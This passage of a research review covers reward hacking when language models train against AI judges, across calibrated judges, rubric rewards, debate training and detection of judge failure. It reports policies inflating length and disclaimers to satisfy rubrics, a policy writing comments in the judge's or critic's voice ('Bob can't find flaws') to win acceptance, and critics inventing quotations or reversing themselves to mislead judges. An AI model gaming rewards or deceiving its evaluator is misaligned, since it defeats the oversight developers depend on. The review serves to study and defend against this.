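Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model converted for general decision-making, with an added output layer that reads a probability directly from the model's internal state. They ask whether the answer is correct with the options in both orders, average the two probabilities to get $p$, and convert it into the reward

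$$r = \sigma\big(1.036\,\operatorname{logit}(p) - 0.556\big)$$

The two constants come from other models' answers to mathematics problems. A raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.85, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.36.

The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 steps on competition mathematics and tested it on 500 new problems. For comparison, they used the original 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as an ordinary judge, taking the probability it assigned to each option's letter. They applied the same averaging and the same kind of calibration to both.

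| Reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| Judge with the added output layer | 76.8% |
| Correct answers | 76.9% |

Training against either judge improved the policy, and the new judge worked as well as an answer key. This shows that a judge without the correct answers can be a good reward, at least for a short run. The new judge also stayed better calibrated during training. Over 25,600 answers, its calibration error (the average distance between its scores and the actual share of correct answers) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary judge.

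The better scores didn't clearly produce a better policy. The policies trained with the two judges differed by 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, so a judge that ranks answers better had no right answers to separate from wrong ones.

Calibration also can't change which of two answers the judge prefers, because the formula for $r$ always gives a higher reward to an answer with a higher raw score. If the judge rates a convincing wrong answer above a correct one, it will still do so after calibration. Wang's rewards had been adjusted with two constants in a similar way, using answers from the policies themselves, and the policies still learned to exploit them. The new judge ranked answers slightly better than the ordinary one, but calibration wasn't the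 reason. When the researchers gave both models newly trained output layers, the new judge still did better on three of four benchmarks, so its advantage seems to come mainly from the underlying model.

Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no sign of judge exploitation, since the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. But the conditions were favourable, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy and a short run. The policy was also right nearly three quarters of the time on the test problems, which by Zhou's formula limits how far a judge could overrate it there. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company built the judge, and they acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong model teaching a weak one.

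When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge became overconfident. Its average score was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. Accuracy on the test problems rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training on the correct answers, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest recalibrating the judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but haven't yet tried this. An answer key can supply those labels in mathematics, but people would have to write them in the fields where developers most need a judge.

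## Do written rubrics make an AI judge harder to exploit?

A rubric is the closest substitute for an answer key on an open-ended task, because it replaces one overall verdict with narrower yes-or-no decisions. Rubrics didn't prevent exploitation when Liu and colleagues gave them to a 14-billion-parameter judge, but that judge still produced a single score from 0 to 9 rather than separate yes-or-no decisions.

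The simplest rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also allow for criteria that describe faults, which have negative weights $w_k$:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $k$ true of the answer and 0 if it doesn't, so an answer also earns credit for each fault it avoids. Here is an invented rubric for a question about a parent with a sudden, severe headache and blurred vision:

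| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises going to hospital at once | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that doctors will need a brain scan | 2 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a false medical claim | −2 | No | Yes |

Both answers score 6 out of 8, or 0.75, because mentioning the scan makes up for the false claim. Without the last criterion, the short answer would score 0.67 and the long one 1, so training would favour the long answer.

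Experts sometimes write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test of medical answers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a process in which rubric writers first read several model answers and restate what the user wants. If they took "improve my Spanish" too literally, they might reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

Training runs use thousands of prompts, so models often write the rubrics instead of people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, asked GPT-4.1 for criteria with weights from 1 to 3. Each criterion had to test one thing and include any fact the judge would need, so one about naming Canada's capital had to say that it is Ottawa. A model can also learn to write criteria from human comparisons, as has been done for research reports. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prioritises criteria that a program can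 check, to leave the policy less room for exploitation.

### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang and colleagues argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from failing to tell excellent answers from good ones, and that rubrics can correct this. They start from the policy that maximises a reward under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. This policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

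To simplify the problem, they treat both proxy and gold rewards as ranks among the starting policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If an answer with proxy rank $u$ has true rank $q(u)$, the trained policy beats the starting policy with probability

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to high proxy ranks. With $\beta = 0.1$, 63% of the trained policy's answers come from the tenth with the highest proxy rewards, and less than 1% come from the bottom half. The KL divergence is 1.3 nats regardless of the proxy's errors. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a proxy soon does almost as well as a perfect one even if it ranks only the best tenth of answers correctly.

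However, their formula doesn't imply that confusing excellent answers with good ones is enough to cause a collapse. If the proxy reversed the order of the best tenth and ranked everything else correctly, a heavily optimised policy would still win about 90% of the time. Quality collapses when bad answers get high proxy rewards, as answer C did in the earlier three-answer example.

Zhang and colleagues draw criteria from strong answers. They collect 16 answers to each prompt from several leading models and score them with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then compares the top two and adds or sharpens criteria to capture the difference. The process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring the answer to mention urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

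They tested the rubrics by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a finished model of the same size. In the table, "good" answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the last row, which uses the wider pool. The last column shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of Qwen3-8B's answers.

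| Rubric | Health: win rate | HealthBench score | Finance: win rate | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Refined with one great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Refined with four great, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% |

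Better answers led to better rubrics and better policies. Agreement is below 50% because ties count as errors, so this doesn't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with one pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Rubrics refined with four varied pairs delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it.

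The test follows Gao and colleagues' design and uses GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the results, so it misses any fault that GPT-4.1 overlooks. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because physicians wrote the criteria. But HealthBench is also a rubric, and a policy could score well on it while getting worse in ways that its criteria don't cover.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

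Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested rubric rewards using about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues had used gpt-oss-120b as their gold judge, and their policies had deceived it. After training, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers.

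To measure exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits a criterion that it did not credit at the previous checkpoint, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. Over all prompts and criteria, the exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k\,J_k}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k}$$

If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 200 and the panel unanimously rejects the credit for 80 of that weight, the rate is 40%. The measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a credit as wrong only when every panel member rejects it.

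| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel majority before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Results were similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In medicine, the rate under the weak judge again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

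Some of this rise might have happened without the policy getting better at fooling the judge. Once a policy has learned the criteria it can meet, mistaken credits make up a larger share of the new credit it gets. But in the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's reward kept rising.

Results on HealthBench were similar. On 1,000 of its questions, graded by GPT-4.1, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. It lost 19% of its gain according to the scores Mahmoud and colleagues list, though they give 25% in their text. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

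The panel is also an imperfect reference. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well the models' decisions agreed with those of medical and science experts, with 100 as perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 74.5 to 76.3. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

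The training judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. In 36% of 53,447 cases, the judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, instead of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

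Splitting compound criteria should prevent many mistakes of the first kind, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues asked for criteria that each test one thing. But *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* recommends splitting only down to the smallest *meaningful* unit, because partial credit for fragments can reward confidently wrong answers.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) produced similar failures by planting known biases in a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalisation gap, a warning signal that requires no panel.

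### When the rubric itself is the problem

A stronger judge applies the criteria more accurately, but it can't penalise faults that the criteria leave out. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with the one trained under the strong medical judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model won with the rubrics and lost without them on 304 of the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie.

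The panel's ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to presence-based criteria, which test whether an answer contains something, and only 8.6% to absence-based criteria, which test whether it avoids errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

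However, the "rubric-free" judges still had instructions to rate conciseness, count false claims, and mark a long list with several errors below a short answer with none. Under these rules, an answer can lose marks for factual correctness just because it contains more claims. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to how many of these criteria an answer met (−0.01). So training may have made the answers longer without making each claim less reliable. More false claims are still harmful in medical advice, but human readers might not weigh length as heavily as the panel did.

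The overall rating fell less under the strong judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and didn't test whether changing the balance of the criteria would improve the policy, so they present the rubrics' emphasis on content as a plausible explanation.

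Drawing criteria from the best answers may not correct this imbalance. When Zhang and colleagues classified the changes that GPT-4.1 made to medical rubrics, penalties and prohibitions came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing great ones (56.5% against 43.5%), probably because weaker answers contain more faults to notice.

### Penalising faults

Adding criteria for what an answer should avoid may not be enough, because an answer can earn back the points it loses. In the headache example, the false claim cost the long answer two points, but the brain scan earned them back. A veto prevents this by setting the whole reward to zero when the judge finds a serious fault, so the long answer would score 0 and the short one would keep its 0.75. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, such a fault can cancel the credit for both the final answer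 and the other criteria.

Negative criteria can confuse a judge, because "yes" means the answer is bad. The grading prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore tells the judge to return "true" when the undesirable behaviour is present. *V-Rubrics* words each criterion so that a positive verdict always means a better answer. Neither solution helps the judge recognise a false claim. The judge can check whether an answer mentions a scan just by reading it, but it needs medical knowledge to check that the answer contains no medical errors.

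*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both fixed and changing penalties by training Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps. Gemini 3 Pro compared Qwen's answers with GPT-4.1's. With an ordinary fixed rubric, Qwen's win rate peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Adding two general criteria against reward hacking kept the win rate steadier, but it began to fall after about step 220. This suggests that fixed penalties stop some tricks, but the trained model later finds others they don't cover.

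### Changing the criteria during training

Li and colleagues' own method revises the rubrics during training. At each step, a larger Qwen model compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote earlier. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the larger model rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that acts as a veto. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy supplied Python code. The new criterion specified a broadcast script. If the larger model finds no exploitation, it adds or sharpens a criterion based on the most important difference in quality between the two answers.

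The win rate rose throughout the run and finished at 47%. Li and colleagues also tested the two kinds of revision separately. When the larger model only added criteria for quality, much as Zhang and colleagues recommend, the win rate rose quickly but peaked at around step 200 and then fell. When it only repaired exploited criteria, the win rate stayed fairly stable at a lower level. The veto also helped, since replacing it with ordinary averaging lowered the repair-only policy's score on Arena-Hard 2.0, the newer version of the public benchmark, from 5.3 to 3.4.

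The 47% probably overstates the policy's performance, because the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. On Arena-Hard 2.0, the full method scored 10.7, well above the 2.0 for a fixed rubric but far below GPT-4's 79.3. The run also lasted just 300 steps, whereas the most serious deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment appeared only after 700.

Several other systems revise rubrics in a similar way. *DR Tulu* (2025), a model for long research reports, trains with rubrics that evolve. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), it keeps adding negative rules for new forms of reward hacking. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a record of past exploits and applies a stronger penalty if one returns. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defective rubrics before training starts, and this could be combined with later revisions.

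Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose an easier remedy that needs no new criteria. Many rubrics repeat general items such as "well-organized", which a policy can satisfy on every prompt by opening with a neat bulleted summary. The method therefore leaves out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Within a step, the judge scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

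Yang and colleagues, some of whom also work at Scale AI, used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. On science questions, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with about half the criteria left out. On medical questions, the average gold score late in training was 28.2% with the full rubric and 30.1% with criteria left out. Each condition had only one run. Leaving out criteria slows the decline and adds almost no overhead, but the judge still can't penalise a fault that none of the criteria mention.

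Revising the criteria can cover such faults, but Shan and Shao (2026) warn in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that when the rubric and the policy change together, they can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift away from their original purpose. In Li and colleagues' method, the GPT-4.1 reference answers guard against this. When people checked the larger model's decisions about exploitation, they agreed with 99.1% of those it made with a reference answer and 67.1% of those it made without one. Mistaken decisions could do a lot of harm because a veto cancels all the other credit. A developer training a small model can get reference answers from a stronger one, but a developer training the strongest model available may need people to write or check them.

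## Can an adversarial critic keep a weaker judge reliable?

A developer training the strongest model available can't get reference answers from a better one, but can have the model look for faults in its own work. In debate training, one copy of the model answers a question, another copy attacks the answer, and a weaker judge reads both and decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

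The argument for debate draws on complexity theory. A judge with little time who checks answers alone can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If two players debate perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger. The judge never has to follow the whole argument, because each player can challenge the other's case one step at a time until the dispute comes down to something easy to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes versions of the game in which the player arguing for the correct answer scores higher on average, even with limited computing time.

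These results assume that both sides play well, which training may not achieve. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a more elaborate game, in which one copy splits a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The models came to exploit bad estimates or make moves that carried no information. A model that small may be too weak to argue well, but Guan and Hou also blame the training method. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had more success with reading questions, but its debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a policy to write better answers.

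### One round of debate training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in August 2026, tests this directly. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The tasks were problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. The judge could solve about 66% of them. The policy started slightly below the judge but soon overtook it.

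In each round, the policy first acts as the solver. It reasons in private, then writes a solution for the judge. The same model, with a different prompt, then acts as the critic. It reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short attack. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the attack, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times. If $k$ votes favour the solver, the rewards are

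$$R_{\text{solver}} = \frac{k}{8}, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - \frac{k}{8}$$

With six votes, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards always sum to one, so each role gains only what the other loses. About half of each training batch compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that win the most votes. The rest compares several attacks on the same solution, and both parts update the same parameters.

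After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver learns to give correct answers.

The method could scale because the critic improves along with the policy, whereas a frozen judge doesn't. Any trick that wins the solver undeserved votes gives the critic something to expose. But the critic's reward comes from the same judge, so the critic can also exploit the judge's weaknesses.

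### Measuring whether the judge still works

Exploitation can therefore go in two directions, towards accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. Wang's fooled fraction counts only wrongly accepted answers. Kenton and colleagues instead use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong:

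$$\text{MCC} = \frac{C_a W_r - C_r W_a}{\sqrt{(C_a+C_r)(W_a+W_r)(C_a+W_a)(C_r+W_r)}}$$

$C_a$ and $C_r$ are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $W_a$ and $W_r$ are the same counts for wrong answers.

In an invented example, a judge sees 700 correct answers and 300 wrong ones. If it accepts 650 of the correct answers and 90 of the wrong ones, it gives the right verdict 86% of the time and has an MCC of 0.66. If training leads it to accept 690 correct answers and 270 wrong ones, it is still right 72% of the time, but accepting every answer would score 70%, and its MCC has fallen to 0.20. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of exploitation. They used the true answers only to measure the MCC and the policy's accuracy, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

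### A slightly higher peak that lasts

When the policy trained on the judge's votes without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC steadily fell. Accuracy on new problems rose and then declined. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 | 3 |
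| Judge with a critic | 0.747 | 4 |
| True answers | 0.773 | 1 |

The run with verifiable rewards shows roughly how much accuracy this training could add with a perfect judge. Debate closed this share of the gap:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 45\%$$

This percentage is rough because it divides one small difference by another. If debate's peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval (0.737), it would be 23%. The interval is probably too narrow, since Kenton and colleagues counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The top of the scale also depends on a single run.

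Staying near the peak score matters more than how high the peak is. The researchers could find the best point to stop the judge-only runs because they had the true answers. A developer who needs an AI judge usually doesn't have them, and could stop at the 0.726 peak only by luck. With debate, stopping late does much less harm.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-player game steady, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and trained the solver on only half of each batch. After the same number of steps, the solver had therefore been optimised much less than in the judge-only runs. Those runs differed from one another only in their random seeds, so none tested the lower learning rate, which would show how much this matters. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because debate also reached a higher peak, and solvers and critics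 from neighbouring points in training had stopped clearly beating each other by about 40% of the way through.

The answers also changed in kind. Without a critic, the policy learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. One problem has a boss adding nine letters, one at a time, to the top of a pile, from which a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. It asks in how many orders the remaining letters could be typed after lunch if letter 8 is already done. The policy assumed that letter 9 would always come next and counted 128 orders. Its solution included the remark "Bob can't find flaws", Bob being the critic's name in the prompt, and the judge accepted it. (Letter 9 may already be finished or may arrive later, and the correct count is 704.)

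Such tricks work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. This may be why the gap between rewards on training problems and rewards on new ones was smaller with an AI judge than with true answers. It also suggests that a model could learn a trick from a few exploitable prompts and use it on many others.

With a critic present, the solver stopped impersonating people, though it still took shortcuts. In one problem, it found the smallest value of a variable that met a necessary condition and treated it as the answer. The critic pointed out that the equation had only one real root at this value, but the problem required three positive ones. The judge then ruled against the solver.

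### A weaker judge and an extra round

To test debate with a worse judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off Flash Lite's reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, which probably left it unable to solve the problems itself. Its MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the solver could also answer the criticism. Accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, the policy came close to the accuracy it had reached with the ordinary judge and a critic. Like any switch to a weaker judge, this test doesn't help settle Wang's question of whether the judge's skill or its lead over the policy matters more.

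The transcripts are less encouraging than the curves. With the weakened judge, the critic routinely invented quotations or claimed that the solver had misread the question. When allowed a rebuttal, the solver responded with accusations and text in capital letters. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates. In preliminary runs with the ordinary judge, allowing a rebuttal had not helped.

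When the solver was prompted to give wrong answers, accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the same peak as without the instruction, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This was a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal learned in training.

### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. According to the researchers' post, the policy's accuracy collapsed. The researchers got the results above by limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 visible words and lowering its reward when it wrote more. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate training will normally end with the critic exploiting the judge.

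The 150-word limit can be too short to explain a subtle error. It also didn't make the critic honest. In some runs, the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did late in training, because it got no reward for conceding.

In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the solver and used the true answers to reward the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or the judge may rarely change its vote. In either case, a critic that recognises an error may still fail to convince the judge.

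Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) showed the problem with the critic more clearly. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, they also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, and accuracy rose while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. In the longer version of the game, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then call it wrong in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers.

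The solver could keep improving under such a judge because what it learns depends on how much more often correct answers win than wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge alone accepts 95% of correct answers and 80% of polished wrong ones, so being right raises the chance of winning by 15 percentage points. With a harsh critic, the judge accepts 55% and 15%, and being right raises the chance by 40 points. If the solver is right 90% of the time, the share of correct verdicts falls from about 88% to 58%, even though the training signal now favours correct answers more strongly. The MCC rises from 0.18 to 0.24. Wells and colleagues measured the share of correct verdicts, so their falling figure isn't directly comparable with Kenton and colleagues' stable MCC.

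### Does the critic need training?

If debate works because the critic keeps up with the solver, then optimising the critic should help. Gould and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tested this in 2026 without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 attacks on each solution, and a weaker model judged every pairing. To imitate training, they selected the solutions that did best and the attacks that did most damage. In the limit, this selects the solution $a$ that survives its strongest critique $c$:

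$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

where $J$ is the judge's estimate that the solution is correct.

On programming questions, solutions selected by the judge's score alone became less accurate as the score rose. Adding one ordinary critique reversed this, but selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference on programming, visual puzzles or formal proofs. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critique generally added little. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having the judge score the same solution several times.

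One of the winning attacks shows that a critic can persuade the judge without being accurate. The task was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with several arms. The critic tested a proposed formula on a centre with two neighbours and claimed that the answer should be 4, not the formula's 6. This convinced the judge. The formula is wrong, but the correct answer is 5 (one step to the first neighbour, then four on average to reach the other).

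Kenton and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion, calling it essential to train the critic. In their preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The set-ups differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
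| Private reasoning | Yes | Yes, cut to 768 tokens | No |
| Tasks | Hard mathematics with room to improve | Easier mathematics, mostly solved at the start | 28 questions in programming, puzzles and proofs |
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n with up to 20 solutions |
| Limit on the critic | 50–150 words | 768 tokens | A request for one to three paragraphs |
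| Policy's accuracy | Rose and held | Rose | Usually rose when a critic was added |

The amount of optimisation is probably the most important difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions allows a KL divergence of at most about 2 nats, and it can only find tricks that the model already uses occasionally. Reinforcement learning can make the model use a rare trick on every question, as it did with the impersonated judge. An ordinary critic may be enough against light optimisation but fail once the solver has learned to get past it. Arcadia Alignment's critic also had to argue without thinking first, so it often raised false objections before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. The researchers say their results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful.

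Private reasoning and harder tasks may also explain why Kenton and colleagues had less trouble with the critic than Wells and colleagues did. When most solutions are already right, a critic has few real errors to find and can win mainly by bluffing. But the word limits also differed, and nobody has varied these features one at a time.

### When is a critic likely to help?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that developers could check before training. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming and visual puzzles. They compared debate with having the stronger model defend its answer unopposed.

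Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and made no clear difference for the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many correct answers it rejected. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and these models weren't trained to win, which could still teach an initially informative critic to bluff.

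Another way to restrain the critic is to have something other than the judge check its claims. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic must name one specific requirement that the answer probably fails, and an external validator then checks the answer against it. This leaves less room for rhetoric than a free-form attack, but it needs a validator that can determine whether the answer meets the requirement.

Debate requires no human preference labels during training, but it needs more training steps, and people still have to design the rules and audit the results. All the main experiments used tasks with checkable answers. An essay or a research plan has no definite answer for the judge to work towards, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive nonsense to be much harder to tell from sound reasoning in such cases. They suggest in their post that a stronger model's verdicts could serve as ground truth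 when testing debate on these tasks. But Liu and colleagues' policies deceived a gold judge of this kind, so people would also have to read at least some of the answers.

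## How can a failing judge be detected, and how many human labels does that take?

A developer training against an AI judge has to decide when to stop, and the judge's own scores are little help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs with rubrics, the training judge's reward peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it. With the weak judge, reward from the panel of stronger models had already peaked midway through training. Without an answer key, a developer can try to pick a good judge in advance, watch the run for signs that the judge is failing, or pay people to label some of the answers.

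### Why a good test score isn't enough

Developers usually choose a judge or reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. It also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies, as happened with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) also note that better tests of reward models haven't made the models correspondingly more useful.

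Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for a test that predicts over-optimisation better. They had each of 14 public reward models pick the best of up to 1,024 answers to 500 high-school mathematics problems. They then fitted one curve, $g(d)$, to the reward model's scores for the selected answers and another, $f(d)$, to how often those answers were correct. As in Gao and colleagues' formulas, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The degree of over-optimisation is the area between the curves, relative to the area under the true one:

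$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^{d_{\max}} |f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^{d_{\max}} f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}$$

For the invented curves $f = d(1-0.2d)$ and $g = d(1-0.1d)$, with a maximum $d$ of 2.4, the area between the curves is 0.46 and the area under $f$ is 1.96, so their ratio $\gamma$ is 0.24. A perfect reward model would have a $\gamma$ of zero.

Measuring $\gamma$ directly requires scoring more than 500,000 answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues built 16 tests that need less scoring. The tests differed in where the right and wrong answers came from. The table shows how well some of them predicted $\gamma$ across the 14 reward models. An $r^2$ of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

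| Right answers | Wrong answers | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| The same solution, rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 |
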